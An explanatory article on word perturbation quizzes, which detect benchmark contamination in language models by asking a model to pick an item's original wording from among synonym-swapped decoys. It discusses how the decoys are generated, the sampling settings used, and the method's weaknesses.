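# Word perturbation quizzes for detecting memorised benchmark items

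## Benchmark contamination and the idea of a wording quiz

A word perturbation quiz tests whether a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, was trained on a benchmark's items. The tester shows the model the original item among near-copies in which synonyms replace some of the words, and asks which version was published. A model that answers correctly far more often than chance was probably trained on those items. Golchin and Surdeanu (2023) introduced the method in *Data Contamination Quiz*, and researchers were still using it in late 2026.

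A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with known answers. Developers run a model on it and publish the score, which readers use to compare models. XSum, for instance, pairs BBC news articles with one-sentence summaries, and the model has to write the summary from the article. Benchmark makers usually split a benchmark into partitions. XSum has 204,045 articles for training, 11,332 for checking progress (the validation partition), and 11,334 for the final score (the test partition).

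That final score measures ability only if the test items are new to the model. Contamination is the presence of a benchmark's items in a model's training data. A contaminated model can repeat a stored answer instead of working one out, and its score then overstates what it can do on new problems. *Towards Data Contamination Detection for Modern Large Language Models* (Samuel, Zhou and Zou, 2024) counts exposure during either pre-training, in which the model learns from a huge body of mostly web text, or fine-tuning, the shorter training on selected examples that follows. Contamination with test items invalidates the benchmark, while contamination with the benchmark's training items does less harm, unless the developer advertises the model's ability to do the task from few or no examples.

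Benchmark items can enter training data by two routes. A developer may train on the official files, which is fairly easy to avoid, or the model may pick up copies from elsewhere on the web, which Golchin and Surdeanu (2023), in *Time Travel in LLMs*, call nearly impossible to control. Restrictive licences do not always prevent such copies. Golchin and Surdeanu found copies of the OntoNotes and CoNLL-2003 datasets on the sharing site Hugging Face, although the licences prohibit sharing them this way.

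*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), which covers 20 benchmarks, reports that some newer base models (models that have only been pre-trained) also reproduce complete test questions and reference answers that were not in the prompt. Giving no credit for those items lowered some models' scores substantially and changed their ranking.

### Testing from the outside

A developer who holds the training data can search it for benchmark items. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open-source models, reports one such search. The developers indexed the text of 208 benchmarks in overlapping runs of eight units, looked for the same runs in every training document, and removed documents that matched the benchmarks on which they report results. At most 0.026 per cent of the documents in any one part of the data matched. The paper adds that such a search will not find paraphrased or translated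 items.

A developer can hold the training data and still miss a leak. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026), the technical report on the model Soofi S, discloses contamination with GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions. The developers tracked benchmark scores during the last stretch of training and saw no suspicious jump. They learned of the leak because outsiders inspected the open training data. They had been selecting partitions by name, and they now check every dataset against a list drawn from its original publication.

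Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues (2026), in *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World*, audited 23 model releases from 2024 to 2026 and found no contamination analysis in 87 per cent of them. The three releases that included one were all for open-weight models, which anyone can download, and none were for the eight closed models. *Excess Separability* (2026) observes that training data is usually unavailable to outsiders, so most work on detecting contamination relies on methods that don't need it.

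Some of those methods still need access to a model's parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and text from its training data tends to get higher probabilities than unfamiliar text. One method, Min-K% Prob, averages the log-probabilities of the least likely words in a passage, because a passage from the training data should contain few very unlikely words. Another compares the probability of a benchmark's items in their published order with their probability in shuffled orders. Samuel and colleagues could run neither method on GPT-4 or Claude 3, because the companies that own those models keep the parameters private.

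Users of a closed model have black-box access, meaning they can send and receive text but see nothing else. A contamination test for such a model therefore has to work through questions and answers alone. Golchin and Surdeanu designed their quiz for this situation.

### One question from the quiz

An item in XSum's test partition summarises a news story about the hotel chain Premier Inn, which had plans to put £35m into three new hotels in Edinburgh and improvements to two others. The original is the item in its published wording. Golchin and Surdeanu had GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, rewrite it with synonyms, and each rewritten version is a decoy. The name, the sum, the city and the numbers of hotels are the same in all four sentences. These are the words that differ:

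| Option | Making the news known | Committing the £35m | The three new hotels | The two others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | "revealed" | "allocating" | "the opening of" | "the refurbishment of" |
| B (original) | "announced" | "investing" | "opening" | "revamping" |
| C | "declared" | "investing" | "set up" | "modernize" |
| D | "announced" | "spending" | "open" | "renovate" |
| E | None of the above | | | |

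An instruction above the options names the dataset and partition. The model taking the quiz must pick the option that exactly matches an item in that partition and answer with a single letter, choosing E if it does not know. The instruction also includes a hint that the options are similar in meaning and that only one has the exact wording.

All four sentences fit the facts of the story equally well, so a person who had never read the summary could do little better than guess, while someone who knew it by heart would pick B at once. Golchin and Surdeanu apply the same reasoning to models. Because the options mean the same thing, only the exact wording separates the original from the decoys. A model that keeps choosing the original must therefore be responding to its wording, most likely because that wording was in its training data.

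One correct answer is weak evidence that a model has seen an item before, because a model guessing uniformly among five options would pick the original about one time in five. This rate is called the chance level. Golchin and Surdeanu therefore draw 100 items at random from a partition and ask the model a question about each. The share of questions on which the model picks the original is its recognition rate, which is evidence of earlier exposure only if it clearly exceeds the chance level.

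The argument also needs several premises:

- The decoys must read as naturally as the original. Otherwise a model with a taste for fluent English could find the original without remembering anything, an objection that Samuel and colleagues raise.
- The model must not favour an option for its place in the list, a tendency known as position bias.
- No other clue may give the original away, such as a name or a number that the decoys get wrong.

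Even if all of this holds, the quiz cannot show which source the model learned the wording from. XSum takes its text from BBC articles, so a model might have learned the Premier Inn sentence from a news page without being trained on XSum.

### Recognition and recall

The quiz measures whether a model recognises wording, although people often describe it as scoring recall. Recognition means picking a text from a list, which is much easier than producing it, as recall requires. A witness, for example, may be able to pick a face out of a line-up without being able to draw it. Either recognition or recall can be a sign of verbatim memorisation, which means that a model has retained the exact wording of a text in its training data.

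Golchin and Surdeanu had built a test of recall, the completion test, a few months before the quiz. The tester gives the model the dataset's name, the partition and the first part of an item, and asks it to write the rest exactly as published. One example comes from WNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which the reader has to work out what a pronoun refers to. The first part is about a dog that chased a cat up a tree, and ends "It waited at the top." With the dataset's name in the instruction, GPT-4 continued "The cat waited at the top", which is the published sentence. With a general instruction that left out the name, it wrote a longer sentence with the same meaning. In the better of the two scoring procedures they tried, a partition counts as contaminated if the model completes one of ten sampled items exactly or two almost exactly.

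When a model completes a long passage exactly, the result is hard to explain without memorisation. A failed completion is harder to interpret, because the model may have stored the text but refuse to reproduce it, or miss the published wording because of randomness in how it generates text. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 finished a film review from the IMDB dataset word for word, while the November version declined to continue the same review because it was copyrighted. Both versions picked the right option when Golchin and Surdeanu turned the review into a quiz question, presumably because a one-letter answer contains no copyrighted text for a filter to block. This is a single example, but it shows why a test with such short answers appealed to people who study closed models.

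*How Much Is Left Matters* (2026), a later study of completion tests on mathematics problems, found evidence of both false alarms and missed contamination. It traced most false alarms to items with only a few words left to complete. When models saw the first 80 per cent of a problem, they exactly completed 8.6 per cent of the true negatives, a set of only 60 problems that they could not have memorised. Models fine-tuned from heavily flagged base models showed almost no recall, so a clean result for a fine-tuned model does not rule out contamination of its base model.

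In principle, a recognition test should catch some memorisation that a completion test misses, since a memory too weak to reproduce a sentence may still influence a choice between four versions of it. But a model is very unlikely to reproduce a long sentence by luck, while a random pick from five options is right a fifth of the time. A model may also prefer one version for reasons other than memory. A recognition rate of 60 per cent does not mean that 60 per cent of the items were in the training data. Uppadhyay and colleagues make this point about their own quiz results, which they treat as measures of recognition, not of the fraction of a dataset that leaked.

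### From the first version to current use

The completion test appeared in August 2023 and the first version of the quiz in November. That version had four options, the original and three decoys, with no "none of these" option. The original was always option D. Golchin and Surdeanu chose D because models picked it least often in a side experiment where all four options were decoys. They put the original there so that a preference for certain letters would not be mistaken for memorisation. A fixed position works only if every model picks the same letter least often, but their later measurements showed that these preferences vary by model and dataset. The current five-option version, the Data Contamination Quiz (DCQ), adds a "none" option and corrects for position bias by putting the original in the positions that the model being tested tends not to pick on that dataset.

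In 2024, Samuel and colleagues re-tested the method alongside four others, on newer models and harder benchmarks, and called it the Word Perturbation Quiz (WPQ). The name also covers their adjusted version, in which they instruct the model that writes the decoys not to change proper nouns or numbers.

By the time Golchin and Surdeanu (2025) published the DCQ in *Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics*, they had narrowed their claim. Early versions of the paper described the quiz as estimating contamination in general, whereas the current version limits this to verbatim contamination, meaning items that went into the training data word for word. They leave other forms, such as exposure to information about a dataset, to future methods.

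Researchers have since applied the quiz to material quite unlike the English news and reviews of the first version. In October 2026 Uppadhyay and colleagues applied the DCQ to 85 combinations of dataset and language, with seven models. A month later, *Seeing Is Locating* (Wongso, Muhammad and colleagues, 2026) included it among three contamination tests for a benchmark of geographic judgement. The paper studies decision models, which return a probability for each label on a given list and write no text, so they can be tested with multiple-choice questions but not with completion tests.

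## Writing the altered versions

The perturbing model is the language model that writes the decoys, and the tested model is the one that takes the quiz. A tester can reuse one set of decoys for every tested model, so a flaw in the decoys affects all the results.

### From a benchmark item to four decoys

Golchin and Surdeanu start from their random sample of 100 items, or from the whole partition if it has fewer than 100. For HumanEval, a programming benchmark, they use all 164 problems, as OpenAI did in its contamination analysis of GPT-4.

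They send GPT-4 one item at a time, with instructions and a blank form for the answer but no worked example. The form repeats the dataset's column names, so a decoy for XSum starts with "Summary:", just as the original does. In paraphrase, the rules are:

- Replace words with synonyms that fit the context.
- Keep the meaning and sentence structure of the original in every detail.
- Make the four versions different from one another, and do not include the original.
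- Change nothing except individual words. Copy every symbol exactly, along with the item's label if it has one (such as "positive" for a film review).
- Return the versions in order, in the given format, with no explanation.

The prompt does not say how many words to replace or which ones. GPT-4 decides both, and the decoys vary accordingly.

GPT-4 writes all four decoys in a single reply. This probably makes them more distinct, because the earlier versions are in the model's context while it writes the later ones, whereas four separate requests might all return the same obvious synonyms. The Premier Inn question used three decoys from one such reply. In the unused fourth, the company "stated" that it was "committing" the money to "launch" three hotels and "upgrade" two others. Golchin and Surdeanu need the fourth decoy for a preliminary quiz that measures position bias, in which all four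 versions are decoys. In the main quiz, the original replaces one of them.

The last step is to check that the four versions differ from each other and from the original. This catches copies, but a decoy with a spelling mistake or only one changed word in a long paragraph would pass.

Even the published example departs slightly from the rules. One Premier Inn decoy changes "opening three new hotels" to "the opening of three new hotels", which alters the grammar as well as the words. Another uses "modernize" in a summary of a BBC story. A reader who knew that the BBC writes "modernise" could suspect that version was altered without having seen the original.

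Samuel and colleagues kept most of this prompt for the WPQ and extended it to ten rules. Apart from the rule on numbers and proper nouns, the additions adapt the prompt to multiple-choice benchmarks. The instructions for the answer choices conflict, because the opening paragraph requires word-level changes to them and the fourth rule forbids any changes.

### Temperature and top-p

When a language model writes, the software picks each token (a word or part of a word) at random according to the model's probabilities. Two settings control how random the pick is.

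Temperature controls how even the probabilities are. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. Lower values favour the most likely tokens, and at zero the software always picks the most likely one. Higher values give unlikely tokens a better chance.

Top-p removes the least likely tokens. With top-p at 0.9, the software ranks the tokens by probability, keeps the fewest top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 90 per cent, and picks from those.

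Suppose that a perturbing model has to replace "investing" in the Premier Inn sentence and considers only four words. The probabilities in the second column are invented, and the other columns follow from them:

| Candidate | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 2 | Temperature 0.9 and top-p 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| spending | 50% | 68% | 38% | 55% |
| committing | 30% | 25% | 29% | 31% |
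| allocating | 15% | 6% | 21% | 14% |
| gambling | 5% | 1% | 12% | 0% |

At temperature 0.5, most decoys would contain "spending", so they would differ less from each other. At temperature 2, they would vary more, but about one in eight would use "gambling" for what the company was doing with its £35m, and the tested model could reject that version for its meaning alone. More randomness therefore tends to make the decoys more varied but lower in quality. The last column keeps most of the variety and leaves out the one bad synonym.

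That column uses the WPQ's settings. Golchin and Surdeanu chose a temperature of 1 to encourage diversity, noting that it was the default for tasks such as conversation and storytelling. The main studies compare as follows:

| Study | Perturbing model | Temperature | Top-p | Did the perturbing model also take the quiz? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golchin and Surdeanu (DCQ) | GPT-4 | 1.0 | not reported | Yes |
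| Samuel and colleagues (WPQ) | LLaMA-3-70b-chat | 0.9 | 0.9 | Yes |
| Uppadhyay and colleagues (DCQ in many languages) | GPT-4.1 | not reported | not reported | No |

No study of word perturbation quizzes seems to have varied these settings systematically. Each of the three studies used a single perturbing model and did not compare temperatures, so nobody knows how much a recognition rate would change if the tester rewrote the decoys at another temperature. Differences between the DCQ's and the WPQ's results are also hard to trace to one cause, because the perturbing model, the sampling settings and the prompt all differed.

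*Mitigating Paraphrase Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors via Paraphrase Inversion* (2024) trained a model to recover human-written text from machine paraphrases of it. Paraphrases written at lower temperatures were easier to reverse, which the paper attributes to their lower diversity. If synonym swaps behave the same way, decoys written at a low temperature might make it easier for a tested model to work out the original, although whole-sentence paraphrases are a much looser kind of rewriting than synonym swaps.

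*SPENCE* (2026) comes closest to a direct test. It looks for contamination in benchmarks where a model turns an ordinary question into a database query. It rewords the questions, ranks the rewordings by their distance from the original, and measures how much accuracy falls as the distance grows. With two models on four benchmarks, the trend was the same at temperatures 0 and 1. This is mildly reassuring, but the experiment changed the temperature for both rewording the questions and writing the queries, and it measured accuracy on a task rather than the choice of an original from a list.

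### Which model should write the decoys

In the first two studies in the table, one model both wrote the decoys and took the quiz. A model that can recognise its own writing could rule out the decoys and pick the original without remembering it. A preference for its own writing would instead lower its recognition rate.

The choice of model to write the altered versions may affect the results. In *DE-COP* (2024), a similar quiz for books, the tested model has to find the exact passage from a book among paraphrases of it. The quiz is scored by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen book the model is likely to have seen scores higher than a randomly chosen recent book, where 0.5 is chance. Claude 2.1 reached 0.948 when its predecessor Claude 2.0 had written the paraphrases and 0.884 when ChatGPT had written them. The paper suggests that a model may be slightly better at identifying text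 it has generated itself.

The comparison involves only one tested model, and ChatGPT's paraphrases may have differed from Claude's in other ways. It is also unclear why recognising its own paraphrases would help a model separate old books from new ones, since that skill should raise its results on both.

Word choice seems to affect whether models recognise their own text. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) found that swapping two words for synonyms made models significantly worse at recognising their own answers, with a larger effect on stronger models. A decoy differs from its original only in the words that the perturbing model chose, so a model that takes its own quiz might notice them. But the rest of the decoy is the original author's text, which may leave too little of the model's own style to recognise. A tester could test this by having two models write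 decoys for the same items and giving both quizzes to both models.

Uppadhyay and colleagues avoided the problem because GPT-4.1 was not among the seven models they tested. But they still relied on it to find good synonyms in every language they studied, including several in which language models have had little training text.

A tester can alter some benchmarks by rule instead of using a perturbing model. Wongso and colleagues used geographic descriptions that consist largely of coordinates, an address and distances to nearby places. For each of 200 descriptions, they wrote three decoys by changing the fifth decimal digit of the coordinates, which moves the location by a few metres, and shifting the distances by 0.1 km without changing their order. These decoys contain no awkward synonyms, and the tester can alter other texts in exactly the same way for comparison. Wongso and colleagues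 did this with control items, similar texts that the tested models could not have seen because they were unpublished. Both models still picked the unaltered version of these items more often than chance, so decoys written by rule can contain clues too.

### What the human raters checked

Golchin and Surdeanu asked three experts to rate GPT-4's decoys for 60 items, 15 each from XSum, WNLI, AG News (news articles) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). The experts gave separate ratings of good, fair or poor for two qualities:

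- **Meaning:** whether the decoys kept the substance of the original and changed only individual words.
- **Sentence structure:** whether they kept its construction and reproduced every symbol and letter detail.

Three experts rated the meaning and structure of the decoys for 60 items. By majority vote, with ties going to the lower rating, the meaning was good for 95 per cent of the items and the structure was good for all of them. All three experts rated the meaning good for 50 items and fair for two, and disagreed about the other eight. All three rated the structure good for 56 items.

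These results are good evidence that GPT-4 usually followed the instructions on short English texts. They are weaker evidence of how well the raters could tell good decoys from bad ones. Studies like this often report a kappa statistic, which corrects the raters' agreement for the amount expected by chance. Golchin and Surdeanu left it out because nearly all the ratings were "good", so chance agreement was high. They also warn that the sample contained too few "fair" and "poor" ratings to show whether the raters agreed on those.

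The larger gap is that nobody asked the experts whether a decoy read as naturally as the original. Samuel and colleagues' objection about fluency therefore stands, since a decoy can score well on meaning and structure and still read awkwardly. For example, in the quiz question based on an IMDB film review, the original says that a comedy's satire is "much closer to reality than is" another programme, and one decoy has "way closer to reality than is". The decoy keeps the meaning and structure, but few people would combine the casual "way" with the formal "than is". A model could choose the original because it reads more naturally.

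One way to check for such clues is to give the quiz to people who have not read the texts. If they find the originals more often than chance, something other than memory must be helping them. *DE-COP* included a similar test, in which human evaluators tried to pick out the real passages. They did better on recently published books than on older ones, while language models did better on the older ones. This makes it less likely that the models' advantage on older books came only from worse paraphrases of those books. Golchin and Surdeanu's ratings cannot support a similar argument, because their experts judged the decoys and did not take the quiz.

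### Decoys that are too close or too easy to reject

Perturbation distance is the percentage by which a decoy differs in wording from its original. Uppadhyay and colleagues report it for their quizzes but give no formula, so it is unclear whether they counted words, characters or something else.

A common way to measure how much two texts differ is to count the fewest word insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one into the other, then divide by the number of words in the original. The Premier Inn summary has 19 words, and its four decoys are between four and eight changes away, or 21 to 42 per cent. Counting characters would give different figures, so Uppadhyay and colleagues' percentages are best compared only with each other.

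Their distances across the 85 combinations of dataset and language ranged from 5.8 per cent for the Amharic version of AfriMGSM (school mathematics problems in African languages) to 48.1 per cent for the English version of Global MMLU (exam-style questions on many subjects). Eight combinations fell below 10 per cent.

Uppadhyay and colleagues describe the quizzes for those eight as close to unsolvable. When the decoys are nearly identical to the original, the tested model has little basis for telling them apart, and its recognition rate stays near chance whether or not it saw the items in training. A low score on such a quiz is therefore no evidence that the benchmark was absent from the training data. The option "none of these" does not help much either, because most of the models guessed among the other options and hardly ever chose it in the preliminary quiz, where it was always the right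 answer.

Decoys can also be too easy to reject. If the perturbing model misspells a word or changes the original's meaning, the tested model can reject that version without having memorised the original, which raises its recognition rate. Perturbation distance doesn't reliably reveal this problem, because a spelling mistake may barely increase the distance and still give a decoy away, while a decoy with many well-chosen synonyms can be far from the original and still read naturally. A tester can use the distance to find quizzes that are probably too hard, but needs a competent reader of the language to find those that are too easy.

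Both faults are more likely in languages that the perturbing model knows less well, which makes comparisons between languages risky. Tested models generally had higher recognition rates in English than in other languages. English benchmarks may have leaked more, since more English text circulates on the web, but a perturbing model that writes weaker decoys in other languages could produce the same pattern with no difference in contamination. Uppadhyay and colleagues conclude that testers need to validate the quiz separately in each language.

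### How small a difference can a model recognise?

The 10 per cent mark is a rough guide, since Uppadhyay and colleagues did not test how recognition changes with distance. *Recognition, recall, and retention of few-shot memories in large language models* (Orhan, 2023) describes an experiment that predates the first quiz and borrows its design from psychological studies of human memory. Its results suggest that language models can detect differences much smaller than 10 per cent, at least under favourable conditions.

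Orhan collected 6,007 sentences from posts published on four blogs between April and October 2022, so that the models would not have seen them before. He trained each model on 600 of these sentences, showing it every sentence one, two or three times. He then paired each studied sentence with an unfamiliar one, which he called a foil. In one experiment the foils were unrelated sentences from the same blogs. In another they were paraphrases, and in the hardest version they differed from the studied sentence by a single synonym. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 wrote the paraphrases and the synonym foils. For example, one studied sentence says that people have "no obligation" to give you their money, and its foil replaces "obligation" with "duty".

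Orhan compared each model's loss on the two sentences instead of asking it questions. Loss measures how badly a model predicts a text, and is lower when the text is more familiar. If the studied sentence had the lower loss, he counted the model as having recognised it, so chance was 50 per cent. He tested 19 models, with 125 million to 13 billion parameters, and repeated each experiment four times with different sentences.

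After one exposure, almost all the models recognised the studied sentences with very high accuracy, even against the synonym foils. The synonym foils and paraphrases were somewhat harder than unrelated sentences. After two or three exposures, accuracy was nearly perfect in every experiment. Recall after one exposure was much weaker, and no model came close to completing every sentence exactly when given the first half.

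The "obligation" sentence has 21 words, so its foil has a perturbation distance of just under 5 per cent, counted in words. That is below the 5.8 per cent for Amharic, though the two figures may not be on the same scale. So a small distance need not make recognition impossible. A model's probabilities may reveal something different from its answers, and a quiz for a closed model has access only to the answers.

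Orhan's set-up also made recognition easier than it is in a real contamination test. He tuned the training settings for each experiment to get the best memory performance, and he tested the models right after training them on the sentences. A benchmark item may be a tiny part of a model's training data, followed by much more text. He did measure forgetting in one model, GPT-J (6 billion parameters), which he had trained on each sentence three times. When it was then trained on news sentences, its recall fell sharply within about ten updates (single adjustments of its parameters). Its recognition of ordinary sentences declined much less over as many as 100,000 updates.

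The synonym foils also call for caution because a blogger chose the word in the studied sentence and a language model chose its replacement. The studied version may therefore have been more natural from the start, and a model could have given it the lower loss before any training. Orhan reports losses before and after training for the experiments with unrelated sentences and random words, but not for the synonym foils. Without that baseline, one cannot tell how much of the accuracy in the hardest experiment came from memory.

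## Why names, numbers and labels must stay unchanged

A tested model can also reject a decoy because it gets a fact wrong. Samuel and colleagues raise this objection to the DCQ, whose prompt did not explicitly require proper nouns and numbers to stay unchanged. The prompt did require every decoy to keep the original's label, the answer or category that the benchmark attaches to the item. A model that has never seen the item might therefore reject a decoy from general knowledge, or because the altered text no longer fits the label. Its correct picks would then overstate contamination. Samuel and colleagues give no examples, so the two below are invented.

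### A company with the wrong name

Suppose that a news benchmark contains a sentence about the energy company Shell, and that the perturbing model twice mistakes the company's name for an ordinary noun:

| Option | Text |
|---|---|
| A | Shell has revealed plans to launch a research centre in Aberdeen. |
| B (original) | Shell has announced plans to open a research centre in Aberdeen. |
| C | Husk has announced proposals to open a research centre in Aberdeen. |
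| D | Casing has declared plans to open a research centre in Aberdeen. |

A model that has not memorised the sentence may still have learned that Shell is a large company and that Aberdeen is a centre of the oil industry. Nothing it has learned suggests that firms called Husk or Casing operate there, so it can rule out C and D and guess between A and B. This raises its chance of picking the original from one in four to one in two. If only one option had an implausible name, the chance would be one in three, and if three did, the model would pick the original every time.

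These figures leave out the option "none of these". If a model guessed that option as often as each of the others, its chance of guessing correctly would start at one in five and rise to one in four, one in three and then one in two.

A wrong name does not always reveal a decoy. If the perturbing model had replaced Shell with BP, which also has a long history in Aberdeen, general knowledge would be little help in identifying the decoy.

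### A changed number beside an unchanged answer

The other example imitates GSM8K. The original problem reads: "Maria buys 4 boxes of 12 pencils and gives away 9 pencils. How many pencils does she have left?" The benchmark's answer, 39, appears under every option.

| Option | Changed wording | Correct result | Fits the answer 39? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | "purchases 4 boxes" | 39 | Yes |
| B | "buys 5 boxes" | 51 | No |
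| C (original) | none | 39 | Yes |
| D | "boxes of 10 pencils" | 31 | No |

A model that can do the arithmetic can rule out B and D, which again leaves a one-in-two guess. If A had a wrong number too, the model could identify the original with certainty. Without the answer, all four problems would make sense despite the changed numbers.

Because of this clue, a model that can solve the problems would get a higher recognition rate than one that cannot, even if neither had seen them. A tester could then mistake greater mathematical ability for heavier contamination.

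Changing a number can also make a label wrong. Some benchmarks ask whether one sentence follows from another, and for these Golchin and Surdeanu put both sentences and the label in each quiz option. If the first sentence says that a firm hired 300 people and the second says that it hired more than 250, the label is "entailment". Changing 300 to 200 in a decoy would make that label false.

If the decoys for a film review were labelled "favourable" and the original "positive", a model that knew the benchmark's categories could pick the original without having seen the review. Both the DCQ and WPQ prompts therefore keep the label unchanged, and the reworded text must still fit it.

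### How many bad decoys would matter?

A few bad decoys raise the chance level only slightly. Let *q* be the probability that the tested model can reject any given decoy, and suppose that the model guesses evenly among the versions that remain. If the faults occur independently, averaging over the possible numbers of rejected decoys gives an expected chance level of

(1 + *q* + *q*² + *q*³) / 4

The chance level is 25 per cent when no decoy is faulty, 28 per cent when a tenth are, 31 per cent when a fifth are, and 47 per cent when half are. Faults raise it more when they cluster in the same items. If a tenth of the items had three faulty decoys and the rest had none, the chance level would be 32.5 per cent. Clustering is plausible, because decoys written in a single reply may share a mistake.

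The formula suggests that this clue alone cannot explain the highest scores. GPT-4 scored 79 per cent on GSM8K's training partition in the DCQ. To reach that score by rejection and guessing, it would have had to reject about 84 per cent of the decoys. Errors are unlikely to have been that common, because experts rated GPT-4's decoys highly in an assessment that covered symbol and letter details.

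Lower scores are more vulnerable to faulty decoys. In the multilingual quizzes of Uppadhyay and colleagues, average recognition rates for the eight datasets ranged from 14.7 to 32.6 per cent, so a modest share of faulty decoys could account for much of any excess over the 20 per cent chance level.

The DCQ's correction for position bias would not remove the problem. In the decoy-only preliminary quiz, a model can answer "none of these" either because it has memorised the original or because it detects that the numbers are wrong. GPT-4 gave that answer to 52 per cent of the preliminary questions on GSM8K, and either explanation could account for this.

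### The added rule and its gaps

The WPQ's prompt adds the line "No numbers or proper nouns are changed." The closest instruction in the DCQ's prompt is to comply with "every specific symbol and letter detail". GPT-4 seems to have applied that to names and numbers, at least in published examples such as the Premier Inn question. One decoy for the IMDB film review changes "the teaching profession" to "the education profession" but keeps the reviewer's 35 years. However, examples chosen for a paper may be better than average, and a weaker perturbing model might need the explicit rule more.

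A decoy can follow the rule perfectly and still not fit its label. If it says that Maria "receives" 9 pencils instead of giving them away, every number is intact, but the answer becomes 57. Changing words such as "half", "each" and "more than" can also change the answer. The rule also leaves borderline cases to the perturbing model, such as whether "a dozen" may replace "12".

Some WPQ quizzes may have left out the answer that a changed number would contradict. Samuel and colleagues removed the "answer choices" from several datasets, including GSM8K, before writing the decoys. GSM8K has no answer choices, so they presumably removed the answer itself. If so, a changed number in their GSM8K decoys would have been much less revealing.

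### Checking that the decoys comply

A tester could check most of this automatically:

1. Extract every number from the original and from each decoy, convert number words and abbreviations to one format, and compare the lists.
2. Run a named-entity recogniser, a program that marks the names of people, places and organisations, on both texts and compare the names.
3. For mathematics problems, solve each decoy and compare the result with the benchmark's answer.
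4. Rewrite any decoy that fails.

The third step would catch the "receives" error, which the first two would miss. Name recognisers also make mistakes. *When Flores Bloomz Wrong* (2026), a study of contamination in a translation benchmark, used one to find names and then corrected missing or wrong labels by hand.

No study of the quiz seems to report whether the names and numbers in its decoys match those in the originals. Golchin and Surdeanu's expert ratings come close, but cover only 60 items. *Do Language Models Know Their Slang?* (2026), which used a DCQ on 100 items from a dataset of queer slang, went further in that one of its authors validated every decoy by hand. However, the rules in its prompt do not mention names or numbers, and the paper does not list what the author looked for.

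### Does the rule change the results?

There appears to be no experiment that runs the quiz with and without the rule, so the case for it rests on argument and not on a measured effect. The published scores cannot fill the gap, although both founding studies tested the same June 2023 version of GPT-4 on some of the same partitions:

| Partition | DCQ, no explicit rule | WPQ, with the rule |
|---|---|---|
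| AG News, test | 91% | 72% |
| IMDB, test | 82% | 70% |
| GSM8K, training | 79% | 72% |
| HumanEval, test | 57% | 83% |

Three scores are lower with the rule, as we would expect from Samuel and colleagues' argument, but the fourth is much higher. The studies also differed in many other ways, any of which could have affected the scores more than the rule did. For instance, each DCQ figure is the highest score across several positions of the original among the answer options.

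A proper test would take little work. The tester would write two sets of decoys for the same items, one that follows the rule and one that doesn't, and give both quizzes to a model known not to have seen the items. Any difference in recognition rate would then come from the clues that the rule removes.

Some indirect evidence supports the rule. The geographic decoys of Wongso and colleagues differed from the originals only in their numbers, and they gave clues even for unpublished texts. However, the changes were too small for general knowledge to explain the models' preference.

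A related test of memorisation shows how much such a clue can help a model. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) hid one word of a benchmark item and asked the model Qwen3.8-27B to restore it. On benchmarks made of sentence pairs, the model restored 43 to 70 per cent of the words exactly. Many of the hidden words also appeared in the other sentence of the pair, so the model could have copied them instead of recalling them. When they hid only words that appeared nowhere else in the item, the rate fell to between 23 and 35 per cent.

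### Names as evidence of memory

The drawback of this rule is that names can be very good evidence that a model has memorised a text. In *Speak, Memory*, Chang, Soni and colleagues (2023) used names to find out which books ChatGPT and GPT-4 had memorised. They took 100 passages from each of 571 works of fiction, choosing passages that contained one character's name and no other names. They replaced the name with a blank and asked the models to fill it in, a task known as a name cloze. One of the researchers tried it without looking anything up and got none right. Always answering "Mary", the most common name in the set, would have been right 0.6 per cent of the time.

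GPT-4 restored 98 per cent of the names in *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* and 76 per cent in the first Harry Potter book. It averaged 24 per cent on the novels published before 1923, but 2 per cent on English-language fiction from outside Britain and the United States. The older model BERT scored almost zero on nearly every book but 13 per cent on *Fifty Shades of Grey*, which Chang and colleagues found in its training data.

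A later re-test, *Detecting Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (2026), also found that models were more accurate on texts from the training data, by about 10 per cent for newer models. It calls this the strongest evidence of memorisation in its experiments. *OWL* (2025), which extends the task to several languages, gives a likely reason. Models tend to find characters' names hard to predict, so a correct answer probably comes from memory.

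Some names are easy to guess, however. *ANIMASK* (2026), a study of role play in stories, used a name cloze to screen out stories that its models might have memorised. The study reviewed every warning by hand and found no memorisation. It traced some warnings to names that models often guess anyway, and replaced one story because any model could guess its names.

Distinctive words also seem to help a model retrieve the rest of a memorised text. In *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024) studied 442 paragraphs that the small model GPT-Neo 125M could continue exactly for 50 tokens after seeing the first 50. They replaced the first 50 tokens, one at a time, with random ones. Most paragraphs were fairly robust to this, but replacing one of a few distinctive tokens could change the whole continuation. In one paragraph, replacing "email" made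 the model go wrong after about five tokens, although the word came about 20 tokens before the continuation began.

Stoehr and colleagues also found a component of the model that responded mainly to rare tokens. Its attention to a token correlated at −0.97 with the token's frequency. They suggest the model may identify a paragraph by its rare words and use them to look up the rest. This is a hypothesis about one small model, and the experiment tested recall, not recognition. The distinctive tokens included "Washington" but also "Subscribe" and "offers", so a rule that protects only names and numbers still lets the perturbing model replace some distinctive words.

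In a quiz that follows the rule, every option contains the same names and numbers. A model that has memorised only the fact that Premier Inn was spending £35m in Edinburgh cannot use that fact to identify the original, because the options differ only in ordinary words such as "investing" and "spending". The rule therefore removes some evidence of memorisation along with the misleading clues.

The unchanged names may still help the model recall the surrounding words. *Detecting Data Contamination in Large Language Models* found that models restored a hidden name more often when the other names in the passage were visible, though those names also provide context that could help a model infer the hidden name without having memorised the passage. *When Flores Bloomz Wrong* replaced names in the source sentences of a translation benchmark and found that the models' output then overlapped less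 with the published translations. The paper interprets this as reduced recall, but part of the drop would occur without any memorisation, because a correct translation of the altered sentence contains the new name and the published translation doesn't.

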